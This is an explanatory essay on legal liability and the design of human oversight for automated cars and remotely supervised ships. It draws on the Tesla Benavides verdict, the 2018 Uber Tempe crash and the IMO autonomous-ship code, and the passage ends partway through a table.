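The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software delivered over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The new rules cover products placed on the market after that date, so most cars already on the road remain under the previous 1985 directive.

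Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer that still controls the software after the sale can also be liable for a defect that appears later. For instance, if an update makes a car worse at recognising cyclists, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that the car was safe when it left the factory.

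Proving a defect in complex software could still be difficult. The directive lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence, and if a company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect or its causal link to the harm, as long as the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers can contest these presumptions. In most countries, they can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, which may become a common defence for systems that learn from data.

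If a defect and another person's mistake both contribute to an injury, the manufacturer remains liable to the victim for the full damages. The manufacturer can then try to recover part of them from the other person. This would matter when a remote worker gives bad advice and defective software fails to reject it.

The directive does less for shipping. It compensates only individuals, so it could help an injured fisherman but not a company whose ship was damaged. It also doesn't cover damage to property used only for work, such as a boat used only for commercial fishing.

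### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between Tesla and a driver who should have been watching the road. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

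McGee settled separately with the plaintiffs. Tesla went to trial and argued that McGee alone was to blame because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million. Tesla had to pay only its own share of that amount, but the jury also ordered it to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for its conduct:

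0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

Tesla was found one-third at fault but owed about three-quarters of the total damages. The company said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge rejected its request to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial.

The verdict shows that a manufacturer can't rely on a driver's duty to watch as a complete defence. It does not establish that manufacturers are generally a third responsible when a driver looks away. Another jury could divide the fault differently, especially if the driver had not been pressing the accelerator or the company had blocked the system on that road.

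If a court found the car defective under the new European directive, the manufacturer would instead owe the victims the full compensation and could then seek a contribution from the driver. Britain is trying to address the kind of confusion that the plaintiffs blamed on Tesla. From 7 January 2027, new rules will restrict the marketing of driver assistance as self-driving, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*.

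### When a remote human approves the wrong manoeuvre

Suppose a driverless car stops behind a delivery van and sends a remote worker a request to pass on the other side of the road. The worker misses an oncoming cyclist on the video and approves the request. The car pulls out and injures the cyclist.

| Where it happens | Who compensates the cyclist | Who is likely to face the regulator |
|---|---|---|
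| Britain, once the 2024 Act is fully in force | The vehicle's insurer, which may recover the money from whoever was at fault | The licensed operator, and the authorised company if the software was unsafe |
| Germany | The vehicle's keeper and its insurer, without proof of fault | The keeper, and the manufacturer if the car failed to meet the technical rules |
| California | The company, if the cyclist proves that its worker was negligent or its car defective | The company that holds the permit |

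The passengers are not responsible in any of these places, and the cyclist has little reason to sue the worker personally. In Germany and Britain, the cyclist doesn't need to show whether the worker or the software made the decisive mistake. In California, that question matters less if one company supplies both the software and the worker, because it would have to pay either way. If a contractor employs the worker, the companies may disagree about who should pay.

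The supervisor could still face prosecution. Britain's immunity applies only to a user-in-charge inside the vehicle, so it would not protect a supervisor in a control room. A German prosecutor could ask whether the supervisor should have seen the cyclist in the data the car sent. Approving the manoeuvre would itself have breached the supervisor's duty if the picture was too poor to judge. If the picture was clear and the car failed to stop for the cyclist, the car may also have been defective.

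The result in Britain could change if the worker had been driving remotely. Under the 2024 Act, a vehicle drives itself only if no individual is controlling it or monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. Answering a question normally counts as neither, but steering around the van is control, so the worker's legal position would be much closer to an ordinary driver's.

Suppose a supervisor ashore approves a turn to port that takes a cargo ship across the bow of a vessel on its starboard side, and the two collide. Under the IMO's Code, the master is responsible for the ship's safe operation even if someone else approved the turn. The cargo ship broke the crossing rule, so a court would readily find it at fault. Its owner would pay in proportion to that fault, up to any cap, and might pay less if the other ship had failed to act when it could have. The owner could then try to recover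 money from the software company under their contract.

In Porathe's design, the ship carries out its suggested turn when the countdown ends, so the supervisor might not have approved anything. The owner could argue that the supervisor made no decision and so was not negligent. That argument seems weak if the supervisor had time to see the danger and stop the turn. It is stronger if the screen showed the other ship in the wrong place. The case would then depend on whether the court accepts that the vessel itself can be at fault.

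Remote command may also prevent the country where a master works from prosecuting after a collision. Under article 97 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the flag state or the accused person's own country may prosecute a master or anyone else in the ship's service over a collision on the high seas. If a Polish master commanded a Norwegian ship from Scotland, Norway or Poland could bring charges, but Britain probably couldn't, even though the master, the control room and much of the evidence would be there.

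## Is it fair to blame the human overseer?

It is fair to blame overseers who had the information, time and power to prevent harm and did not use them. By that standard, the operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 deserved some of the blame. Prosecutors charged only the operator, although Uber had switched off a safeguard that might have saved the pedestrian and had rarely checked whether its operators were watching the road.

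### Six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A modified Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed her at 39 mph (63 km/h). The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

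| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classes her as a bicycle, but not one in the car's path |
| 1.5 | It sees an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
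| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not register that she was steadily crossing the road. It also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber's operators routinely met such pedestrians, and the company's training prepared them for this.

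Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If, after that second, braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent a crash, the car would only slow gently rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

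### What the operator could have done

Phone and streaming records show that a television programme was playing on Vasquez's account throughout the 39 minutes the car spent on public roads. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times.

Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators record unusual events, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that point. At her sentencing, her lawyers instead said she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She pleaded guilty, so no trial tested that account, but in both versions she was not looking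 at the road.

12News' *Backup driver of self-driving Uber car takes plea deal for fatal crash* reported that Vasquez had less than a second to react, which is roughly how long she had after she looked up, but the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, when it was about 74 metres away, and hard braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. The street lighting was good enough to see Herzberg, and nothing blocked the view.

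*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. That would be too much to expect, but Vasquez needed to respond instantly only because she had been looking away.

Fatigue is a weak excuse too. Vasquez was about two and a half hours into her shift, but she had been driving for only about 45 minutes. She started streaming before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply fade during a long, uneventful drive. Her 73 earlier trips on the route in autonomous mode may have mattered more. The NTSB considered her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it rarely fails.

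### What Uber had switched off and failed to check

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system disabled whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, varying Herzberg's movements in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so these results are optimistic. Uber solved both technical problems before it resumed testing that December, which suggests it could have kept Volvo's system on.

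Uber had also removed the second operator from the car about five months before the crash. Until then, one operator watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber gave both jobs to one operator after it installed a simpler tablet, which let the company run more cars. A colleague in the passenger seat might have seen Herzberg, and would probably have objected to the television programme long before the crash.

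A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retraining nine and dismissing the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had no disciplinary record and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

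The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent more of them and does not assign blame. But its finding of probable cause listed the operator first and the company second, and a reader could easily take that order as a ranking of guilt.

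### Only the operator was charged

The Maricopa County prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, concluded in a letter of 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The NTSB did not publish its findings about the company until eight months later.

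Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. On 28 July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) also required her to compensate victims for any economic loss. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

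At the hearing, the prosecutor argued that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had left her alone in the car, and that a crash had been only a matter of time.

Both arguments are sound. Vasquez could have prevented the death by watching the road, and Uber might have prevented it by keeping Volvo's braking system on, keeping the second operator or checking the footage. Uber's failures do not reduce her blame, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them. The unfairness is that Vasquez was prosecuted for one failure while Uber, which had made several, was not charged.

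### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gives a general explanation for why blame falls on people like Vasquez. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisations behind it. Her argument can be set out in four steps:

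1. People should bear responsibility for an accident in line with the control they had over it.
2. In a complex automated system, designers, managers and regulators share that control with an operator who may have little of it.
3. After an accident, news coverage and official reports concentrate on the operator.
4. Operators therefore tend to bear more responsibility than their control justifies.

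One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no gauge that measured the water level directly. The operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that they made wrong decisions because they had wrong information. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that started the accident.

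The third step is the weakest, because two or three famous accidents can't show how often it happens. Elish chose cases that illustrate her idea. A fair test would also include accidents in which the manufacturer took most of the blame.

The Tempe crash only partly fits the argument. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to understand a plant from misleading information, whereas Vasquez had a clear view of the road and full control of the brakes. The argument describes Uber's escape from prosecution better than it describes her guilt. It would apply more fully to a ship's supervisor who studied the screen carefully and approved a turn because the software showed another vessel in the wrong position.

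### When nobody seems to be responsible

Elish worries that the wrong person will take the blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, worries that there may be no right person. His argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose to act differently.
2. Some machines learn while they operate, so they change the rules they act on.
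3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict or control what the machine will do in a given situation.
4. For some of the harm these machines cause, it is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible.

He contrasts such machines with ordinary ones. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, we blame the person who lit it, but if it explodes, we blame the manufacturer. Owners can learn from a product's instructions what to expect, and by using it as intended, they accept responsibility for the results. This doesn't work for a machine that rewrites its own rules, because nobody can say in advance what its normal operation includes.

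Matthias also describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, we would not blame the technician. A supervisor ashore who loses the link to a ship just before a collision is in a similar position.

The third step is too strong, because a company may be unable to predict a particular mistake but still know that mistakes of that kind will happen. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly warning of its dangers. A company that tests such a machine on public roads can also be responsible for how it guards against mistakes it knows will happen.

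There was no such gap in Tempe, because Uber's engineers had chosen to discard the history of reclassified objects and to delay emergency braking. They changed both rules after the crash, and in Uber's own simulation the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. A real gap would exist only if no reasonable testing could have revealed the harmful action and no reasonable safeguard could have contained it. That may happen, but a company that claims it did should have to show it.

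### What counts as meaningful control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a way to close the gap. They argued that people can control a system without directing each of its actions if two conditions hold. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what the system can do and to accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

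Their reasoning can be put like this:

1. Humans have meaningful control over a system only if it meets both conditions.
2. A system can fail either condition even when someone is sitting at the controls.
3. Putting a person at the controls is therefore not enough to give humans meaningful control.

Uber's car failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved wanted it to avoid people in the road, but its software was not designed to account for people crossing where Herzberg did. Once a crash was unavoidable, the software also prioritized smooth driving over reducing the force of the impact.

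Tracing is harder to judge. Vasquez knew she was responsible for watching the road, and the engineers understood the braking rules. But Uber's test division had no dedicated safety manager, and its head of operations was expected to do that job as well. In a large organisation, the people who understand the system may not be the ones who feel answerable for it. A company can avoid this by making a senior engineer or manager answerable for the design, while the operator remains answerable for watching the system.

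### Whom people blame

Experiments on blame give some support to Elish's worry. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could override the primary driver, and either could be a human or a machine.

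In some stories, the secondary driver wrongly stepped in while the primary driver was acting correctly. Participants put more blame on the secondary driver, whether human or machine. In other stories, the primary driver made a mistake and the secondary driver failed to correct it, so both were at fault. In those stories, when a human and a machine shared the car, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

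Tempe is an example of the second type, because the software misjudged the danger and the operator failed to step in. In Austin, the remote agent's wrong answer reversed the software's correct decision, which makes it an example of the first. The results suggest that the public would blame the agent for Austin and would blame the software too little in a case like Tempe.

Niek Beckers and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022). Their finding is closer to Elish's claim, because participants put most of the blame on the driver even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash.

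But people don't always favour the machine. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado found that participants blamed automated cars more than human drivers for mistakes in the same situations, however difficult the situation was. The results are compatible if people judge a machine harshly when it drives alone but shift the blame to a human who was supposed to be watching it. A company might then protect its reputation by keeping a human in the car, even if that human does little for safety.

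All three studies used invented crashes, so they show how people react to a short description, not how a court would decide after weeks of evidence. The Florida jury in the Benavides case assigned the driver twice Tesla's share of the fault, but it also ordered Tesla to pay far more money. The studies measure opinion, and a common opinion about blame can still be unfair.

### The case for naming one person

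There are good reasons to keep a human responsible even when a machine does most of the driving or navigating. Someone who knows they will have to answer for a crash has a reason to pay attention. If everyone involved can blame someone else, a danger may go unreported because each person assumes another will deal with it.

Blame after a crash is a weak deterrent because crashes are rare. Suppose an operator who watches videos at work has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious crash on each shift, and the company reviews the footage from one shift in 20. A review is then 500 times as likely as a crash to expose the operator. Uber could fire operators for using a phone, but that threat was weak when it rarely checked on them.

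A named person also gives victims someone to question. A company can pay compensation, but a family may want to hear the operator explain what they saw and why they acted that way. The operator is a poor person to ask why the brakes did not work. In Tempe, only the company could explain that.

The argument is stronger at sea, where a ship in danger needs one person whose orders everyone follows. A master who had to negotiate with a software company before changing course could run out of time to avoid a collision. The IMO's voluntary code for autonomous ships gives the master power to match the responsibility. As Leite Neves da Luz explains, a company's safety rules should preserve the master's overriding authority, and the means of overriding the automation should be simple, independent of the system and immediately available. Vasquez had no comparable authority over her working conditions,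 such as whether a second operator rode in the car.

Consent also matters, because a trained professional who takes a safety job knows that others depend on them. Vasquez had completed a three-week course that covered the car's limitations and emergencies involving pedestrians, and Uber had told its operators not to use their phones. It was fair to expect her to follow that rule. But operators can consent only to their own duties, so taking the job did not make Vasquez responsible for Uber's failure to watch its recordings.

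### Duty without the means to carry it out

Leite Neves da Luz's concern about masters who are responsible only on paper is a useful test for all these arguments. He calls the problem a "capability gap", which can come from a lack of information, time, authority or means to intervene. It differs from Matthias's responsibility gap because someone is responsible but can't do the job.

In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude from research on safety-critical systems that an overseer needs enough knowledge to understand the system and enough power to intervene. They warn that the operator may end up with final responsibility despite being less involved and understanding less of what the system does. They also cite research suggesting that people busy with another task need about 27 seconds to recover before taking over an automated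 vehicle. An employer who gives an operator other work and then expects a response within ten seconds has created a gap between what the job requires and what the operator can do.

The table applies the test to three incidents and to the case of a lost connection.

| Overseer | Information | Time | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in Tempe | Clear view of the road | Two to four seconds if watching | Full control of steering and brakes |
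| Remote agent in Austin | Live camera views, though perhaps not clear enough | The car was already waiting | Could tell the car that the bus was loading |
| Captain of HMNZS Manawanui | Knew the ship would not stop, but not that it was in autopilot | 39 seconds on the bridge | Full command |
| Supervisor ashore with no connection | None | None | None |

Vasquez meets the test for blame in the final seconds, so it was fair to hold her responsible for not looking. The agent in Austin may also deserve blame if the images were clear, but not if the bus's lights were hard to make out. The captain had authority but only 39 seconds to find the fault, so it would be harsh to blame her for failing. A captain can still answer for earlier decisions, such as how to prepare the crew. The supervisor with no connection could do nothing, so any blame belongs to whoever let the ship sail without a safe way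 to handle losing contact.

The test is too lenient on employers if it is applied only to the final seconds before a crash. A person may be able to brake at any moment but unable to stay alert through hours when nothing happens. A company that relies on an operator's constant attention should therefore have to show that people can sustain it under the conditions the company sets. Uber could not have shown this for an operator working alone with almost no supervision.

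Applying the test also requires good records. In Tempe, the recordings contradicted Vasquez's claim about the tablet, but they also showed what her supervisors could have seen if they had looked. Under the IMO's code, autonomous ships should record enough data to reconstruct what the operators and the automation did, and keep it for at least 30 days. Vasquez was charged two and a half years after the crash. If a supervisor ashore were charged that late, the records might be the only proof that the screen was wrong or the warning came too late, and they could have been deleted by then unless someone had saved them.

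## What makes human oversight workable in practice?

The most dependable measure is to design the craft to keep itself out of danger without a response from the operator, who may be slow or absent. Better displays, extra staff and training can help when the operator does respond. The evidence for most of these measures is thin, and some exist only as rough proposals.

### A summary first, with reasons on request

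An operator who opens a display under pressure first needs to know what the craft will do next and how much time is left to change it. The display can leave out the system's reasons until the operator clicks for them. This design would have suited the navigators tested by van de Merwe and colleagues, who understood more when the display showed the system's reasoning but took longer to reach an answer. IMO's MASS Code includes a modest version of the idea, in which a sound should guide the operator to the right screen and that screen should show the cause of the alert on request (paragraph 13.3.6).

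Displays that hide some information until the operator opens it have had mixed results. Students who could open a fuller display used the software's advice no more accurately, and marine engineers who had to click to see some readings missed more faults. The engineers' results suggest keeping readings in view and hiding only explanations. Such displays cost little to build, but their designers have to predict what an operator will need, and if they predict wrongly, that information will be hidden when the operator needs it.

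A better view of the surroundings may help more than a better explanation. Zhang and colleagues describe a Norwegian simulator test that compared radar alone with radar plus a narrow camera view. With the camera, the operator slowed before turning sharply, which was more cautious and safer. The operator also reported that a full view from the bridge would have helped sooner. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* reports benefits from a remote workstation with a panoramic picture and spatial sound, which its developers tested on the small ferry milliAmpere1. Wide video needs a fast connection, so a company can't count on it everywhere.

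### A display for sudden alarms

In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe describes a countdown display for a supervisor who has been busy with another ship when an alarm sounds. The display is meant to summarize the situation at a glance, show the software's planned response, and offer simple ways to overrule it.

Porathe wants to avoid a repeat of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the automation suddenly handed the plane to a relatively inexperienced pilot. In Porathe's design, the ship starts carrying out its own plan and lets the supervisor change it, but never hands over control suddenly.

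He illustrates this with a control panel for a small passenger ferry in Trondheim. One column lists the ferry's routine steps and the time left for each, such as 39 seconds until docking begins. If another boat crosses from starboard, a solid green line shows the ferry's chosen path behind that boat, with a certainty score of 98. Dashed green lines show other turns that the collision regulations allow, while yellow and red lines show turns that would break them. The supervisor clicks a line to choose a different turn.

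The display Porathe proposed in 2021 is for decisions between one and ten minutes ahead, and he would leave split-second decisions to the software. The proposal was based on desk research because pandemic restrictions prevented him from interviewing operators. A year later, he was still presenting early concepts in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*.

The display depends on the software reading the situation correctly, and showing a high certainty score could encourage automation bias. To find out whether the display helps, researchers would need to interrupt navigators during another task and include some encounters that the software has misread.

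### Displays that adapt to the operator

Zhang and colleagues propose a display that changes with the operator's condition. The software would estimate how much the operator can take in, using information about the ship and its surroundings along with signs of how the operator is coping, such as slow responses or frequent interventions. It would then choose whether to show an overview, reasons, uncertainties, alternative actions or instructions for an emergency takeover, and adjust this as the operator responds.

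A supervisor who has missed two messages in heavy traffic might see only the next manoeuvre and a way to stop it, but on a quiet crossing they might see the system's full reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues based the framework on a review of 100 studies and have not tested it. The closest test is of Wolf and Diermeyer's remote assistance display, which changed with the phase of the journey but not with the operator's state.

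The hardest part of adapting a display to its operator is judging the operator's state correctly. An operator who responds slowly may be overloaded and need less information, or bored and need rousing. Measuring brain activity or eye movements might distinguish the two, but operators would have to accept being monitored for a whole shift. A screen that rearranges itself can also make familiar information harder to find. A company could avoid guessing the operator's state by changing the display only in response to observable facts, such as the time left to act.

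### Alerts that leave time to act

Early alarms give operators more time, but many turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose a ship's software follows 100 encounters in which the other ship should give way, and five will become dangerous unless the operator acts. If the software sounds an alarm 12 minutes ahead for all of them, 95 of the 100 alarms are unnecessary. If it waits until four minutes ahead, when 80 of the other ships have already given way, it sounds only 20 alarms, of which 15 are unnecessary. But an operator who needs three minutes to understand the situation then has one minute left to act.

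A designer can reduce this problem by marking the other ship quietly on the chart at 12 minutes and sounding an alarm at four. The supervisor can look early if they have time, and the alarm is reserved for urgent cases. Saghafian and colleagues warn that overcautious systems with frequent false alarms can make operators complacent, and that differences between manufacturers' alerts can confuse them.

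The near-grounding of the Viking Sky shows why an alert should also explain what will happen if nobody acts. According to Porathe, the generators gave 18 low-oil alarms between 5 and 9 a.m., and each cleared within seconds. The next alarm came at 1:37 p.m., the first generators shut down eight minutes later, and the ship lost all power at 1:58 p.m. Porathe presumes that the engineers did not realise the warnings could lead to a sudden shutdown.

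Under the IMO's Code, alerts should give operators enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do (paragraph 13.3.3). If practicable, each situation should trigger only one alert. A critical system should also raise an alert when it is about to leave the conditions it can handle. The Code calls for operators to have "ample time" to take over but doesn't specify how long.

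### What the craft does if nobody answers

In IMO's Code, a *fallback state* is the equivalent of a road vehicle's minimal-risk condition. Each ship has an operational envelope, the conditions in which it can operate safely. If one sensor fails, the ship may still be within its envelope and can carry on. If it leaves the envelope, it should notify its operators and enter a fallback state that its designers have planned and tested. A ship may need several fallback states, because no single response is safe everywhere.

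Designers on the MUNIN project planned for a ship to stop if it lost contact with the shore. Porathe, who worked on the project, later argued that stopping might not always be sensible. In mid-ocean, with no other ship within 30 nautical miles (56 km), the ship could hold its course and wait for the connection to return. In the English Channel, it could check for vessels coming up on its starboard side, leave the traffic lane, and then anchor or hold its position while broadcasting a warning by radio.

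A ship that stops its engines can drift safely for less time in a narrow channel than in open water. If it is 100 metres from the channel's edge and a two-knot current pushes it sideways, it will run aground in less than two minutes. With ten nautical miles of open water on that side, it would have five hours. In the channel, the safer response may be to keep moving slowly until the ship reaches a place where it can anchor.

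On the road, too, a car parked at a quiet kerb can wait for help without endangering anyone, but a car that stops in a junction blocks traffic from several directions and may hold up an ambulance. Before entering a junction, a car therefore has to determine whether it can get across. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves so they would not add to the congestion, but some cars were already stuck and blocking others.

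Planning for each location takes time and testing, and a cautious craft will cancel some journeys it could have completed. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that a company that handles a power cut badly should have to prove it can handle an earthquake. That is reasonable because an earthquake could block the kerbs and cut the connection as well as the power.

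When the connection is lost, the supervisor also can't see what the ship is doing. Porathe suggests running a copy of the ship's software ashore and feeding it the same data, so that if the link drops, the copy can show what the ship is probably doing. The prediction soon goes out of date, so it is useful during a short interruption but could mislead a supervisor during a long one.

### Enough staff for a surge

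A legislature can try to guarantee enough remote staff by fixing the number of vehicles per worker. One early version of SB 1246, a California robotaxi bill, required a remote worker for every three vehicles, according to Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*. Another required one for every five, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

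Waymo had 3,000 cars in February 2026, so one worker for every five cars would mean 600 people on duty instead of about 70. In the earlier queueing example, a fleet of the same size needed about 60 workers to handle five times its usual number of requests. Most of the 600 would therefore have nothing to do on an ordinary day, which would be expensive and could leave them bored when a request came.

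Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected that the ratio ignored how many requests for help vehicles make per hour, trip or mile. That criticism is sound, since a fleet whose cars rarely need help can be safe with fewer workers per car. But a regulator would need those request rates, which companies have mostly kept confidential.

According to CalMatters' summary, SB 1246 would require enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. This would stop a surge from overloading the connections, but cars could still have to wait if all the agents were busy. Companies also need staff they can call in quickly and a rule for when to take cars off the road. A standby team costs money every day for an event that may happen once a year, so it makes sense to remove unnecessary requests first, as Waymo did after the power cut.

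Under SB 1246, autonomous vehicle companies would tell local authorities where their vehicles are during a system-wide failure, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Advances, Putting Autonomous Vehicle Companies on the Hook*. Dispatchers could then route ambulances around stopped cars without phoning the company about each one.

### Shifts and qualifications

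Nobody has established how long a remote operator can work safely, and the half-hour watches in the Trondheim experiment were too short to determine this. IMO's Code calls for sufficient rest and for watchkeeping duties that keep operators attentive, but it sets no limit on hours at the screen.

Porathe's proposed readiness levels would also vary the work within each shift. A supervisor might oversee six ships in mid-ocean, fewer in a busy strait and only one while it moors. A schedule would mix these periods so that nobody spends a whole day bored or overloaded. This should cost less than shorter shifts, but each change of ship requires a handover, and the new supervisor needs time to catch up.

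The evidence on who should do the job is mixed. Gamers and navigators performed equally well with the small Trondheim ferry. But research cited by Saghafian and colleagues found that experienced operators were better at avoiding unnecessary interventions and at managing emergencies with several alarms. Both findings could be true, because steering around one boat requires less judgement than deciding which of several alarms matters.

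The Code calls for remote operators to have seafarers' qualifications, plus training in remote work and for each ship they oversee. These requirements preserve knowledge of the sea but make staff harder to recruit. Recruitment could become harder still if crewless ships replace the ships on which officers now gain experience. For road vehicles, the training that the California DMV requires for remote assistants matters more than a driving licence, because the driving test does not check whether someone can judge a school bus from a camera image.

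### Practice and rehearsed failures

Operators who rarely take control need to practise it, as Bainbridge argued. A simulator lets them do this without putting anyone at risk. Alternatively, they can steer the real vessel or vehicle in easy conditions, which is better practice but gives up some of the benefit of automation.

A valid certificate may not prove that an operator has kept up these skills. Under paragraph 14.5.1 of IMO's Code, a national authority may count remote work as sea service when an officer renews a certificate. An officer could therefore renew it after years of supervising ships that never needed manual control, unless the authority also asks for a practical test.

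Simulator training can make people too trusting. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which 82.5% of cadets and 66.6% of experienced navigators reported only slight trust in automation, yet many kept relying on compromised systems at the start of a simulation, partly because instructors had set up the equipment and trainees rarely questioned it.

Rehearsals should therefore include unexpected failures that leave the screen looking normal, as happened on the Royal Majesty. Zhang and colleagues recommend frequent emergency tests and suggest assessing how operators handle faulty sensors, delayed communications and several vessels at once. The Code also calls for drills that involve people both aboard and ashore.

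Regular drills would also show how often operators respond late. If a company gave each of its 50 operators one unannounced drill a month, it would have 600 results in a year. If none of the responses were late, the true rate of late responses would probably be below one in 200. This is much stronger evidence than a 32-person experiment can provide, although operators may be more alert if they know that drills are common.

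### What an inspector could measure

Under paragraph 8.7.1 of IMO's Code, operators overseeing a system should be able to understand its outputs, verify its decisions as appropriate, and intervene or override it if necessary. Paragraph 10.7 requires software to support this with accurate, timely information and feedback.

Paragraph 16.5 calls for a simple, independent and immediate override. The override should not run through the navigation software, because the two could then fail together. A supervisor ashore can use it only while connected to the ship, so the ship also needs a fallback state, however well the override is designed.

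Only one location should be able to control a ship at a time, and the ship and the centre should both show clearly which location has control (paragraph 18.2.5). This could prevent two people from giving conflicting orders. It would not have been enough on HMNZS Manawanui, where the crew knew they were at the controls but did not know the autopilot was on.

A workstation that shows alerts for several ships should sort them by ship and let the operator pass selected ships' alerts to another workstation (paragraph 13.4.2). Sorting addresses the "ship confusion" that Arholm observed. Passing alerts on lets a supervisor concentrate on one emergency, but only if someone at the other workstation has time to take over.

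The table suggests how an inspector could test each of these provisions, along with those on fallback states and on keeping records for at least 30 days (paragraph 9.10).

| Provision | Possible test |
|---|---|
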